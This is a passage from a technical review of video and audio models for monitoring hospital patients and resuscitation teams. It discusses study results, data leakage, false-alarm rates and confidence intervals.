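|---|---|---|---|
| Cramer and colleagues | Heart rate, adult ICU | 67.4% of the recording | 81.9% within 5 beats per minute |
| Cramer and colleagues | Breathing rate, adult ICU | 67.5% of the recording | 63.5% within 3 breaths per minute |
| Grafton and colleagues | Breathing rate, neonatal ICU | 57.8% of the time without staff care | Average error 1.44 breaths per minute |
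| Padaki and colleagues | Heart rate, emergency department | 83% of measurements | Typical error 1.62 beats per minute |
| Padaki and colleagues | Breathing rate, emergency department | 94% of measurements | Typical error 1.71 breaths per minute |

The 57.8% for the babies partly reflects the researchers' choice of quality limits, which they set to accept about 60% of the data. It also leaves out the periods when staff were caring for the baby. The camera gave a valid reading for about 45% of the full recording, which includes those periods and the times when the baby or the camera was out of the incubator. The share of valid readings fell from 63.6% when the baby was uncovered to 51.3% under bedding.

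Under similar limits, the standard monitor's breathing signal was valid for 57.9% of the time when staff were not giving care. The camera and the monitor often failed at different moments, so at least one gave a valid reading for 75.3% of that time. This makes a camera more promising as a supplement to the monitor than as a replacement. The camera was least reliable for slow breathing, which matters most for safety. Below 25 breaths per minute, it gave a valid reading only 25.6% of the time, with an average error of 7.6 breaths per minute. Such slow breathing made up 0.2% of the time when staff were not giving care, and the monitor may also have been wrong then.

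## Recognising what a resuscitation team is doing

An ICU camera mostly records one patient lying still, with one or two staff at the bedside for part of the day. In a trauma room, ten or more people may work on the same patient at once, and the patient often leaves within half an hour. A model for this room has to recognise several activities at the same time, and the people performing them often block the camera's view.

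### What happens in a trauma room

Before the patient arrives, the ambulance service warns the hospital, and a team assembles and prepares its equipment. According to Zhang, Marsic and Burd, up to 15 people may gather. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* describes four resuscitations in Sweden with teams of 9, 11, 12 and 14 people. One person leads, another examines the patient and calls out the findings, nurses prepare medicines, and the ambulance crew reports what happened.

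Staff then move the patient from the ambulance stretcher to the hospital bed and begin the primary survey, which checks for threats to life in five steps, A to E: airway, breathing, circulation, disability (how well the brain and nerves are working) and exposure (undressing the patient to find hidden injuries). A head-to-toe secondary survey follows. At some point several people perform a log roll, turning the patient onto one side together while keeping the spine straight, so that someone can examine the back. The team then deals with the remaining injuries until the patient leaves the room.

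The order of the phases seldom changes, but the procedures within them overlap. While one clinician listens to the chest, another may be placing an intravenous line. Staff may also measure blood pressure in both the primary and secondary surveys, so recognising that procedure does not identify the phase. Researchers therefore treat recognising phases and recognising procedures as separate problems. Each moment of a recording belongs to one phase but can contain several procedures or none.

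Teams review recordings because errors are common even among experienced staff. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite estimates that about 20% of trauma deaths are preventable, and that failures to follow the protocol and gaps in knowledge account for 85% of the human errors behind these deaths. According to *The performance and assessment of hospital trauma teams*, reviewers most often found problems with the airway, breathing and oxygen, and omissions in the secondary survey. The reviewers found errors of process or reasoning in every case but rarely judged that these had harmed the patient.

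*Established Time Goals Can Increase the Efficiency of Trauma Resuscitation* cites studies in which video review improved teamwork, reduced errors and made teams follow the protocol more closely. The effect on patients is less certain. In *The Impact of Trauma Video Review on Speed of Hemorrhage Control*, Maiga, Patel and colleagues (2023) proposed a retrospective study in several hospitals to test whether patients in shock from blood loss do better where teams review video. In *Evaluation of validity and reliability of video analysis and live observations*, van Maarseveen, Ham and colleagues (2022) report that some hospitals send observers into the room instead, mainly because of ethical and legal concerns about recording.

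### Recognising the phase

Zhang, Marsic and Burd used depth video, stored at one image per second, from a single sensor on the side wall of the trauma room, 2.5 metres above the floor. Their model distinguishes five phases: pre-arrival, primary survey, secondary survey, post-secondary survey and patient departure. In the last phase, the patient has gone and staff may still be cleaning the room.

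The model uses two inputs. One is the latest 32 seconds of video, which is long enough to show what people are doing. The other covers the latest 320 seconds but uses only every tenth image, so it also contains 32 images and does not need a larger network. The model scores the five phases from each input and adds the scores. It uses only the short input for the first 320 seconds of a recording. Neither input includes later images, so the model could run during a resuscitation.

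The long input shows the model what happened earlier. Staff bending over a patient look much the same in the primary and secondary surveys, but if the bed was empty four minutes ago, the team is probably still in the primary survey.

A trauma room waiting for a patient can look like one the patient has just left, and even five minutes of video may not be enough to tell them apart. To address this, the researchers added what they call a progress gate. It divides the time since the recording began by the average length of the training videos, which gives a rough estimate of progress when the end time is unknown. It then checks whether any training video was in the predicted phase at that point. If none was, the gate replaces the phase's score, *s*, with (1 − *s*) / 5.

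If the model gives pre-arrival a score of 0.6 when the patient has just left, the gate reduces this to 0.4 / 5, or 0.08. The other four phases share the remaining 0.4, so at least one of them scores 0.1 or more, and pre-arrival can no longer have the highest score. The gate can also reject the correct phase. If a team waits for a patient much longer than any team in the training videos did, the gate will rule out pre-arrival while the team is still waiting.

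The researchers trained the model on 150 resuscitations and tested it on 33 others. It identified the phase correctly in 90.8% of the 32-second test clips, while a similar network using single images reached 74.9%. The short input alone reached 83.7%, adding the long input raised this to 89.3%, and the gate added the last 1.5 points. Extending the long input to 640 seconds did not help (89.0%), and shortening it to 160 seconds removed most of the gain (84.0%). The researchers made these comparisons on the same 33 cases they used for the final score, so 90.8% is probably a little too high.

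| Phase | Share of test clips | F1 score without the gate | F1 score with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-arrival | 19% | 95.5 | 97.9 |
| Primary survey | 8% | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| Secondary survey | 14% | 76.4 | 75.2 |
| Post-secondary survey | 42% | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Patient departure | 17% | 94.8 | 97.3 |

Much of the overall accuracy comes from the easier phases. Labelling every clip "post-secondary survey" would be correct 42% of the time, and another 36% of clips show the room before the patient arrives or after they leave. The gate improved the results only for those periods. The model was weakest on the two surveys, which the researchers consider especially important for detecting errors.

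Villarreal and colleagues obtained a much higher figure in their December 2025 study in *Annals of Surgery Open*. Their model identified the correct phase in 98.3% of frames, according to a summary published by a company that sells video review software. They used recordings from a level I trauma centre, the highest category in the United States, where the median patient was 31 years old. One network extracted movement and appearance features from up to four synchronised cameras, and a second divided the recording into phases.

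The two accuracy figures are not comparable. Villarreal and colleagues had several camera views, and their "acute resuscitation" phase does not require the model to find the boundary between the primary and secondary surveys. Their second network, in its usual form, uses later frames to label earlier ones, which is possible when reviewing a recording but not during a resuscitation. Only 30 of the 95 videos had labels, and these had to be used for both training and testing.

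The researchers' event-level F1 score was 94.1% when they required a temporal overlap of at least 0.25, but 86.3% when they required 0.5. Short phases are the likely reason. In a 25-minute recording, 1.7% of the frames is about 26 seconds. If the model starts a phase 26 seconds late, the overlap is 0.96 for a ten-minute phase but 0.35 for a 40-second paramedic handover. A reviewer could use this model to jump to the right part of a recording, but would need to check the video before using it to time a handover.

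### Recognising procedures

Zhang, Gu and colleagues trained their 2020 model on 185 recordings from a ceiling camera and tested it on 45 others. A video network processes clips of about two seconds and scores five activities independently, so it can detect several at once. The software then averages each activity's scores over that activity's usual duration, which removes errors caused by a briefly blocked view. This smoothing raised the mean average precision from 0.67 to 0.74.

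In that model, the network scores the whole picture at once. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead made their model follow each person separately:

1. A detector draws a box round every person in each frame. It keeps even doubtful detections, because the software cannot follow someone the detector has missed.
2. A tracker predicts where each person will be in the next frame and matches the new boxes to these predictions by position and appearance. For doubtful detections it uses position alone, since the appearance of a half-hidden person is unreliable.
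3. A video transformer converts the clip into a grid of features, each describing a small patch of the picture over a short time.
4. The software cuts out the part of the grid inside each person's box, and a classifier scores the five activities for that person.
5. The software averages each person's scores over neighbouring seconds and then takes, for each activity, the highest score of anyone in the room.

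The transformer had first learned from public videos by reconstructing blocks hidden from it. The researchers continued this training on 170 unlabelled trauma recordings, then used 40 labelled ones to teach it the activities. They tested it on 20 more. The table gives the average precision for each activity.

| Activity | 2020 model | 2024 model without tracking | 2024 model with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
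| Log roll | – | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Placing a neck collar | – | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Holding the neck still | 0.92 | – | – |
| Measuring blood pressure by hand | 0.85 | – | – |
| Covering with a warm blanket | – | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Giving oxygen by mask | 0.82 | – | – |
| Examining the back | 0.75 | – | – |
| Measuring temperature | – | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Placing an intravenous line | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.78 |

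The means cover different activities, so the rise from 0.74 to 0.78 is weak evidence of progress. The comparison with and without tracking is more informative. Tracking did not affect recognition of the log roll or the blanket, which fill much of the picture, but without it the model almost never recognised the two procedures that use small tools. The researchers conclude that 40 labelled recordings are too few for a network to learn by itself which parts of a crowded room are relevant. Adding the 170 unlabelled recordings helped much less, raising the mean from 0.75 to 0.78 without improving the result for intravenous lines.

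Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested the 2020 model on their own data and reported an average precision of 0.02 for intravenous lines, compared with 0.35 in the original study. The model probably did worse because it had far fewer labelled recordings to learn from. If so, the 2024 design makes much better use of a small set of labels, but recognition of intravenous lines improved much less over four years than the rise from 0.02 to 0.45 suggests.

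Average precision also has to be judged against chance, and a model that ranked clips at random would score about the same as the activity's share of the footage. In the 2020 data, the team was holding the patient's neck still in about 45% of the footage, so the score of 0.92 for that activity is roughly twice chance. Blood pressure measurement took up about 2%, so its score of 0.85 is far more impressive. Intravenous placement took up about 7%, so its score of 0.35 is five times chance but still too low for a reliable record.

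### Why intravenous lines are so hard to detect

In the 2020 study, labellers marked the start of intravenous placement when staff put a tourniquet round the patient's arm and the end when they removed it. Staff or blankets usually hid the tourniquet soon after it went on. People can infer that the procedure is continuing because they saw it begin and know how long it takes, but the model had only two seconds of video at a time. Smoothing can bridge a gap shorter than about half the activity, but the gap for intravenous lines was often longer.

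The tools are also too small to show up clearly in the video, which was 640 pixels wide in both studies. In a four-metre view, a tourniquet two centimetres wide is about three pixels across, and the needle is less than one.

Annotators reviewed the test cases in which the 2020 model did well and found that staff had sometimes turned off the lights and used a flashlight to find a vein. Maps of the image regions that influenced the model showed that it sometimes responded to the lit area. A model that relies on the flashlight will miss lines that staff place with the lights on, and may mistake other uses of a flashlight, such as checking the pupils, for line placement. A higher score on the same hospital's recordings could come from learning more such cues.

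Villarreal and colleagues found the same pattern with several cameras and a newer network. Average precision exceeded 66% for X-rays and central lines (catheters placed in a large vein) when a loose match in time was accepted. Precision was modest for ultrasound scans of the chest and abdomen, and poor for intravenous access. An X-ray needs a large machine beside the bed, and placing a central line usually involves sterile drapes and a long procedure. An ultrasound probe is small, and the person holding it bends over the patient.

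More cameras may help with blocked views, as Zhang, Li and colleagues propose, but they will not make the needle look larger or add examples of line placement. A resuscitation may include only one or two line placements, so 40 labelled recordings contain perhaps a few dozen. The 2025 result suggests that extra views alone are not enough, although the summary does not separate the effect of the cameras from that of having few labelled videos.

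### Steps that staff say aloud

Some steps are almost invisible to a camera. For example, a clinician may assess the airway by asking the patient a few questions and telling the team the result. Gao, Marsic and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Context-Aware Multimodal Network*, therefore used sound instead of video. Two microphones pointed at the places beside the bed where key members of the team usually stand. The researchers recorded 168 resuscitations at a children's hospital and divided the speech into 28,468 utterances, averaging 2.3 seconds each.

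The model assigns each utterance to a stage and to zero or more of 22 activity groups. "Can we get an IV?" belongs to the stage before the activity, and "IV is in place" to the stage after it. Video models that only label an activity as present or absent do not make this distinction, which matters when working out whether a delay came before or after the request.

Speech recognition software makes many mistakes in a noisy trauma room, so the researchers relied on keywords rather than a full transcript. They reduced a vocabulary of 4,717 words to 729 keywords by scoring each word for each activity. The score is the word's share of all the words in utterances about that activity, multiplied by the share of the word's uses that occur in those utterances. In an invented example, "blanket" makes up 5% of the words in utterances about temperature, and 80% of its uses occur there, so it scores 0.04.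 "The" makes up 6% of the words, but only 3% of its uses occur there, so it scores 0.0018.

Removing a standard list of common words, such as "is" and "we", lowered the F1 score for stages from 75.4% to 71.8% but hardly affected the score for activities. These words mostly make the difference between asking for a line and reporting one.

The preceding conversation also helped, because a question such as "Any pain here?" could refer to the abdomen, the back or a leg. When the model could use earlier utterances, the F1 score for back examination rose from 51.9% to 71.4%, and the average for all activities from 66.7% to 71.5%. After the researchers added simulated conversations to the training data, the average reached 73.2% for activities and 78.1% for stages. These scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the keywords from all the transcripts, including those used for testing.

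The scores above come from speech transcribed and divided into utterances by hand. Under realistic conditions, performance was about 10% lower with automatic speech recognition, and about 15% lower when the model also had to work with overlapping five-second stretches instead of separate utterances.

Speech seems to complement video well. Intravenous lines are the hardest procedure to recognise from video, but utterances about them had an F1 score of 74.6%, among the better results. This does not show that speech is more accurate, because the video results use a different measure. Recognising that someone is talking about a line also does not establish when the needle went in, and if a nurse places a line silently, the audio holds no record of it. Utterances about respiratory support, which had the fewest examples, scored only 50.1%.

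*Language-Based Process Phase Detection in the Trauma Resuscitation* (2017) describes a network that predicts the phase of a resuscitation from logs of what the team said. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier system that combined depth video, sound and radio tags on equipment. Radio tags could help detect small tools, but someone has to keep attaching them to disposable ones, and many activities involve no object to tag.

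### Newborn resuscitation

Resuscitating a newborn involves fewer people and fewer procedures than trauma care, but delays matter more. *Analysis and knowledge extraction of newborn resuscitation activities from annotation files* (Abukmeil, Meinich-Bache and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 85% of full-term babies start breathing within 10 to 30 seconds without help, and 5% to 6% need ventilation (air pushed into the lungs through a mask). Guidelines advise starting ventilation within a minute of birth. Guerriero and colleagues cite a Norwegian video study in which staff followed the guidelines in only a third of cases.

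Measuring that first minute requires a precise time of birth, which hospitals usually record only to the minute. If a baby is born at 14:02:50 and ventilation starts at 14:03:30, the delay is 40 seconds, but it appears to be 90 if the birth is recorded as 14:02. The NewbornTime project, which supplied some of the recordings that Abukmeil and colleagues used, aims to detect the birth with a thermal camera in the delivery room and the treatment with an ordinary camera above the resuscitation table. Together these would produce a timeline accurate to the second.

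In 2024, people were still making the timelines by hand. Abukmeil and colleagues analysed 108 timelines from Stavanger in Norway and 76 from Haydom in Tanzania. The average stretch of ventilation lasted 10 seconds in Stavanger and 26 in Haydom, although labellers at the two hospitals may have used different rules for when a stretch ends. Chest compressions in Stavanger lasted about three seconds at a time. A model for these births would therefore need to time some activities to within about a second.

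The researchers also converted each timeline into a series of numbers and trained software to group them by outcome: normal, admitted to intensive care or dead. The groups separated clearly in the plots, but the method uses the known outcomes to find the best separation. Only a test on new births could show whether the pattern of treatment predicts the outcome.

Guerriero and colleagues describe two earlier methods for recognising activity in videos of newborn resuscitation. In a 2020 study in Tanzania, Meinich-Bache and colleagues first detected objects such as the suction device, the ventilator and gloved hands, then used separate networks to judge whether anyone was using them. The second step was necessary because a ventilator may be in view while nobody is ventilating the baby. In 2024, Rizvi and colleagues trained a video transformer on the whole picture, without an object detector,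 using both labelled and unlabelled video. For the unlabelled clips, one copy of the model labelled a lightly altered version, and another copy was trained to give the same label to a heavily altered version.

To compare models, Guerriero and colleagues cut 13.26 hours of manikin video from ten sessions into three-second clips and labelled each for ventilation, stimulation, suction and the baby's presence on the table. The results table lists F1 scores for a conventional video transformer, a small vision-language model that answered a separate yes-or-no question about each label, and the same model after training on labelled clips.

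| Activity | Video transformer | Vision-language model, prompted | Vision-language model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby on table | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| Ventilation | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Stimulation | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Suction | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Mean of all four | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Mean of the three treatments | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The last row leaves out the baby's presence, which every model in the table recognised almost perfectly. On the treatments alone, prompting scored much lower than the published average, and the gain from training the vision-language model was larger.

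Two features of the study probably exaggerate the trained model's advantage. The vision-language model received 16 images from each clip and the transformer only eight, which matters for telling whether a hand is rubbing or resting. The researchers also describe the split between training and test data only in terms of clips. If clips from one session were in both sets, the model could have learned how particular people moved in that session. The researchers could easily check this by training on nine sessions and testing on the tenth.

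The F1 score for suction stayed at 0.19 when the researchers trained only a small classifier on the output of the fixed vision-language model, and reached 0.94 only when they also adjusted weights inside the model. The fixed model's output probably lacked the details that distinguish a suction tube in the mouth from one lying nearby. A hospital would therefore need access to the model's weights, which commercial cloud models do not normally provide.

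### Cardiac arrest

In cardiac arrest, the team tries to restart a heart that has stopped pumping blood, mainly by compressing the chest and giving electric shocks. Long pauses in compressions and late shocks are associated with worse outcomes. *Video Review of Cardiac Arrest* (Wolfsohn, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found 76 publications that used video of real arrests in adults, the first from 1992. Forty measured how long interruptions lasted, and 39 measured the time to particular events. Video can also show things that no other record captures, such as where on the chest the compressions land.

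The research is fragmented. All but one of the publications were single-centre studies, and the median number of patients was 71. Only 12 reported how well reviewers agreed. Definitions also vary, so one study may measure the time to the first shock from the patient's collapse and another from the start of the recording. Software trained on one study's labels would reproduce that study's definition, and combining the two sets of labels would produce meaningless averages.

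Only three studies measured care before and after a change. In one, pauses to check the pulse became shorter after the hospital introduced a protocol for using ultrasound during cardiac arrest. Another study the review cites reported that more patients regained a heartbeat after an emergency department introduced mechanical compressions, team-focused care and video review. Because the department introduced all three together, the effect of video review alone is unknown.

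Wolfsohn and colleagues say the main obstacle to wider use is the time experts spend on analysis, and they see automatic timestamps as a future step. Chest compressions should be easier for a model to recognise than an intravenous line, because they are large, rhythmic and repeated for minutes. However, more than a third of the publications reported using mechanical compression devices, and a model trained on people's arms might record a pause when the device takes over.

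Timing pauses in chest compressions also requires high precision, because guidelines usually advise keeping them below ten seconds. If a model ends one stretch of compressions a second early and starts the next a second late, it records an acceptable eight-second pause as ten seconds. A team could correct for a constant error, but the error probably grows when someone blocks the camera's view, which often happens as staff change places.

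### Guidance during the resuscitation

None of the trauma, newborn or cardiac-arrest studies above describes a camera system that advised a team during treatment. Zhang, Marsic and Burd call their phase model a real-time system because it uses only past images, but they tested it on recordings. Their group aims to develop decision support that suggests or checks the next step. Earlier systems of this kind needed a team member to enter data by hand, which is difficult under time pressure.

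Li, Kim and colleagues, in *Human intention recognition for trauma resuscitation*, try to recognise which goal a team is pursuing, so that software could detect when nobody is pursuing a necessary goal. *Real-Time Multimodal Cognitive Assistant for Emergency Medical Services* (2024) describes preliminary work on software for ambulance crews. The software compares images with treatment descriptions from the crew's protocols, so it needs no labelled training video.

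The narrowest tasks look closest to live use. *Deep learning to assess laryngoscope insertion depth during neonatal intubation* deals with placing a breathing tube in a newborn. The laryngoscope, the instrument that opens the way to the windpipe, carries its own camera, so people in the room cannot block the view. The model uses the latest 0.8 seconds of video to judge whether the instrument is too shallow or has reached the area around the opening of the windpipe. It chooses between two answers using close-up video, whereas a model for the whole room must recognise many activities from several metres away.

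Smoothing would also delay recognition in live use, and tests on recordings don't measure that delay. The 2020 trauma model averages its scores over a window centred on the moment being classified and as long as the activity usually lasts. For an intravenous line, that is 131 seconds, so a live system would have to wait more than a minute for the second half of the window. For holding the neck still, the wait would be about two minutes. Averaging only past scores would avoid the wait, but the average would then respond more slowly to changes. The person-tracking model also uses later scores, although its window is probably shorter.

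Alerts about steps the team has forgotten would be the most useful, but they are also the hardest to get right. If software followed a checklist of 20 steps and detected 75% of those the team completed, it would report five steps as missing even after a perfect resuscitation. The team would have to check each one while treating the patient, and would probably soon ignore the list. A reviewer could check the same five steps on the video the next day in a few minutes. Automatic analysis is therefore more useful for review at present, with a person confirming the small procedures.

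## Testing accuracy on patients the model has not seen

A hospital choosing a model needs to know how it will perform on next month's patients. A test on old recordings can predict this only if it resembles that situation. A sound test has five parts:

1. Divide the video by patient, so that nobody appears in both the training and the test recordings. If the model will run in new rooms, keep some rooms out of training too, and test on a later period than the training video covers.
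2. Fix the model, the confidence threshold and any smoothing before looking at the test results.
3. Score whole events, using a matching rule chosen in advance.
4. Run the model on continuous video that nobody has selected, including nights and quiet hours.
5. Report the number of false detections per bed per day next to the share of events found, with a confidence interval for each.

The study of transfers at LDS Hospital gives enough detail to work out what happens when some of these steps are missing.

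### How a model can learn the room

Yeung and colleagues randomly assigned two-thirds of their 563 events to training and one-third to testing. The events came from seven rooms, about 80 per room, so the model had almost certainly trained on every room in which they tested it, and probably on most of the patients. For a test event from a patient with *k* events, the chance that at least one of the patient's other events is in the training set is 1 − 0.33^(*k* − 1). This is 67% for two events and 96% for four. The researchers did not count the patients, but seven rooms over two months provide about 420 bed-days. If stays lasted three or four days, as they did at Stanford, about 120 patients would have supplied the events, an average of four or five each.

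This overlap is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test recordings reaches the model during training and raises its score. A depth image includes details unrelated to a transfer, such as the angle of the bed, the position of the chair and the outline of the ventilator. Suppose one patient in room 3 moves to and from the chair several times a day, so that 30 of the room's 40 labelled events are chair transfers. A model that learned to identify room 3 and always predicted "chair" there would be right 75% of the time in that room without using the patient's movements. Training does not discourage this shortcut, because it lowers the error on the training labels. A random split puts the same pattern in the test set, so the test does not expose the shortcut either. The shortcut fails when the next patient in room 3 is too weak to sit in a chair.

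Researchers can check for such shortcuts by training a simple classifier on the room number alone, or on a single image from before each event begins. If it predicts the activity better than always guessing the most common one, the activities and the rooms are linked, and only a test on other patients or rooms will show how much the main model relies on that link. Zarar and colleagues argue for defining activities by logical relationships, such as a person's position relative to the bed, instead of texture or background. But their model still has to extract those relationships from images, so it needs the same test.

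The way researchers divide the video determines which question the score answers:

| Division of the video | What training and test video share | What the score predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | The same events, patients and rooms | Labels for missing frames in video the model already knows |
| Random events or clips | The same patients and rooms | More events from the same patients |
| By patient | Rooms and staff | New patients in the same rooms |
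| By patient and room | Staff and working habits | New patients in another room on the unit |
| By patient and date | Rooms and many of the staff | Next month's patients |

With only seven rooms, a team can train on six, test on the seventh and repeat this until it has tested on each room once. If the team splits the data by date instead, it also has to decide what to do with patients whose stay crosses the cut-off date, and the simplest option is to leave them out.

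*A View Independent Classification Framework for Yoga Postures* (2022) reports two tests of the same type of classifier on footage of 51 people. The F1 score was 99.7% when frames were split at random and 98.0% when the people in the test set were absent from training. This drop of 1.7 points made the shortfall from a perfect score almost seven times as large, rising from 0.3 to 2.0 points. The gap could well be larger for ICU patients, because they differ in strength, equipment and the help they need, while a yoga posture looks much the same whoever performs it.

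Cutting long recordings into clips causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. *Explaining First Impressions* (2018) describes a dataset of 10,000 clips, each 15 seconds long, taken from about 3,000 online videos. For 84% of the test clips, the training set contained another clip from the same video. The researchers point out that the clips came from different moments, so the pose and camera angle could vary. But the clips usually showed the same person, and clips from one hospital recording would also show the same room.

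Published results sometimes suggest leakage. Test scores normally lag behind training scores and vary more. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) notes that this pattern is missing from a published study of hand signals for rescue drones, and concludes that images of the same people were probably in both sets. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), which discusses the same study, acknowledges that training and test curves alone cannot prove this. It recommends assigning each person to only one of the training, validation and test sets, as was done for HaGRID, a public collection of about 1.1 million gesture images.

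Leakage can also enter through one component of a system. Mendu and colleagues used one model to locate points on patients' bodies and then a second to detect delirium. They trained the first model on all their patients, and acknowledge that their results may therefore overstate how well the system would work on new ones. Separating training and test patients for the second model does not remove this leakage.

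### Fixing the threshold before the test

Suppose a model gives the ten transfers in a test set confidence scores between 0.42 and 0.97. Researchers who look at these scores and then set the threshold at 0.41 can report that the model found all ten, but it would miss a later transfer that scored 0.35. Trying several versions of a model on the test patients and publishing the best result can also overstate accuracy. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a third group of patients, the validation set, to choose thresholds, smoothing and model versions, and then using the test set once.

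A vision-language model also needs to be tested on patients whose video was not used to develop it, even if nobody trains it on hospital video. A team that keeps rewriting its prompt until the score on 50 labelled clips stops rising has fitted the prompt to those clips. Durante and colleagues designed their list of actions without reference to the clips they tested it on.

*Exploring AI-assisted cameras to assess use of contact precautions* shows the value of a fresh test after development has ended. The researchers developed software to detect when staff entered a zone around the patient's bed. In a simulation laboratory, an early version missed entries near the head of the bed, so they revised it and reached a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95% with one camera. In a real ICU room, sensitivity was 98%, but specificity was only 84%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 91%. A hospital that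 relied on the laboratory figure would have expected about a third as many false detections per opportunity as occurred in the ICU room.

### One day of video at 89.2% specificity

Suppose a patient makes ten transfers a day, each lasting nine seconds, the average duration at LDS Hospital. Transfers then take up 90 of the day's 86,400 seconds. A detector with the published mean sensitivity of 87.2% and mean specificity of 89.2% would correctly flag 78 of those 90 seconds and wrongly flag about 9,300 others (2.6 hours). Only 0.8% of the flagged time would contain a transfer.

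The general formula, where *p* is the share of time that the event takes up, is:

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is about 0.1%, so even a low rate of false flags over the other 99.9% of the day can produce more false flags than correct ones.

| Specificity | Time wrongly flagged per day | Share of flagged time that is right |
|---|---|---|
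| 89.2% | 2.6 hours | 0.8% |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 8% |
| 99.9% | 86 seconds | 48% |
| 99.99% | 9 seconds | 90% |

The table keeps sensitivity at 87.2%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold also discards real transfers. The published area under the curve, 0.938, allows a rough estimate of how many. If the confidence scores of frames with and without a transfer follow two bell curves of equal width, a common simplification, that area corresponds to a sensitivity of only about 18% at 99.9% specificity. The detector would then find 16 of the 90 seconds of transfer and still wrongly flag 86 seconds without one. The model itself would have to improve, because changing the threshold would not be enough.

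Ten transfers a day is also a generous assumption. Nurses at LDS Hospital marked about one transfer every 18 hours, and at that rate only about 0.1% of the flagged time would be correct.

The figure of 2.6 hours is not a reliable prediction, because the specificity behind it comes from 5.7 hours of selected video in which transfers took up about a quarter of the time. The frames without a transfer came from just before or after one, when staff were often standing at the bedside and the patient was moving. These frames are probably harder to classify than those of a sleeping patient, so specificity over a whole day could be much higher. But the selected video may have contained few linen changes, portable X-rays or visitors moving chairs, and any of these could cause new errors. The calculation also treats four activities as one. The model scores each activity separately and wrongly flags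 between 7% and 16% of frames, depending on the activity. Over a day, this would add up to about ten hours of false flags across the four activities, some of them simultaneous.

When frames are merged into events, the number of false transfers depends on how long each run of errors lasts. If the 9,300 seconds came in runs of 7.6 seconds, the average length of a detection in the study, the log would contain about 1,200 false transfers a day. If they came in runs of ten minutes, perhaps because a pile of bedding resembled a person getting up, it would contain about 16. Dropping every detection shorter than three seconds would remove many brief errors, but it would also remove real chair exits, which lasted 2.7 seconds on average.

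For these reasons, a ward needs to know the number of false events per bed per day, measured on whole days of video. Staff can also use this figure to estimate the extra work. On a ward with 20 beds, two false alerts per bed per day come to 40 a day, or an average of one every 36 minutes.

Measuring the false detection rate takes relatively little work, because a reviewer only has to check what the model flagged. Sensitivity is harder to measure, since someone has to find the events the model missed. The LDS Hospital team labelled 154 bed exits from up to 10,000 hours of recording, or about one every 65 hours. At that rate, collecting 48 bed exits would require about 3,100 hours of video. Seven rooms produce that much in less than three weeks, but it is too much to watch in full. A practical compromise is to measure sensitivity on events that staff flagged, measure false detections on unselected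 days, and have someone watch a random sample of the remaining hours for events that both the staff and the model missed.

Low specificity matters much less when the event is common. Suppose staff enter an ICU room 100 times a day and approach the bed on 60 of those visits. If each visit is counted once, a system with the contact-precautions camera's 98% sensitivity and 84% specificity would correctly detect about 59 approaches and wrongly report about six. About 90% of its detections would be right, even though its specificity is lower than the transfer detector's.

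### How many events a test needs

The LDS Hospital test set contained 48 bed exits. Suppose that a model finds 42 of them, or 87.5%. Another 48 bed exits would probably give a somewhat different figure, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the one measured. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share *p*, the number of events *n* and *z* = 1.96:

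(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a model detects 42 of 48 bed exits, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 75% to 94%, so it might miss anywhere from one bed exit in four to one in seventeen. The test is also too small to show that this model is better than one that detected 39. With four times as many events and the same detection rate (168 of 192), the interval would narrow to between 82% and 91%.

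The formula assumes that the events are independent, but events from one patient tend to succeed or fail together. A model that has trouble with a patient who always gets up under a blanket will probably miss all of that patient's exits. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of events by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of events per patient and ρ measures how alike a patient's events are, from 0 to 1. If the 48 exits came from 12 patients with four each, and ρ were 0.3, they would carry as much information as about 25 independent exits, and the interval would widen to between 70% and 96%. A team that does not know ρ can resample whole patients at random many times, recalculate the score each time and estimate the interval from the spread of the results. Both methods require knowing which events belong to which patient.

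False detection rates also need a confidence interval. Ten false detections in five bed-days is a rate of two a day, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.7. The interval is wider if one unusual patient caused most of the false detections.

Some published ranges measure how much a model's results vary between runs on the same clips. Durante and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.8% for their best model, with a standard deviation of 0.0 over five runs, so the model gives nearly the same answers each time it processes the same 397 clips. The clips came from only 26 patient stays, and the standard deviation does not measure how much the accuracy would change with 26 others.

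### Headline figures that mislead

A model can have high frame accuracy and still miss entire procedures. In a 25-minute resuscitation, a model that never detects a 30-second temperature measurement still labels 98% of the frames correctly for that procedure. Villarreal and colleagues' model identified the right phase in 98.3% of frames, but that figure does not measure how well it recognised intravenous access.

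An accuracy figure can also mislead when a program that ignores the video would score almost as high. Of the four open-weight models that Durante and colleagues tested, two were right 78.0% and 78.2% of the time, barely above the 77.7% for always giving the most common answer, and a third did worse. The F1 scores show the weakness more clearly. The program that ignores the video scored 45.2 out of 100, because it always answers "yes" for the few actions that appear in most clips. Three of the four open-weight models scored lower, between 22.5 and 41.0. Whatever measure the seller uses, a buyer should therefore ask for this program's score on the same test.

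A detection rate is almost meaningless without a false-alarm rate, since a detector that flagged every second of the day would find every event. This is mainly a concern with commercial systems. Lindroth and colleagues found that two patient-monitoring firms, Inspiren and VirtuSense, offered case studies and white papers, and that a third, Ocuvera, had published fall rates from before and after installation. Hospitals ultimately want fewer falls, but Ocuvera's figures do not show how many alerts nurses answered or whether other changes on the ward contributed to any drop.

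### What the reporting guidelines require

Three guidelines list what researchers should report about medical AI. Which one applies depends on what the system does and how far its testing has gone.

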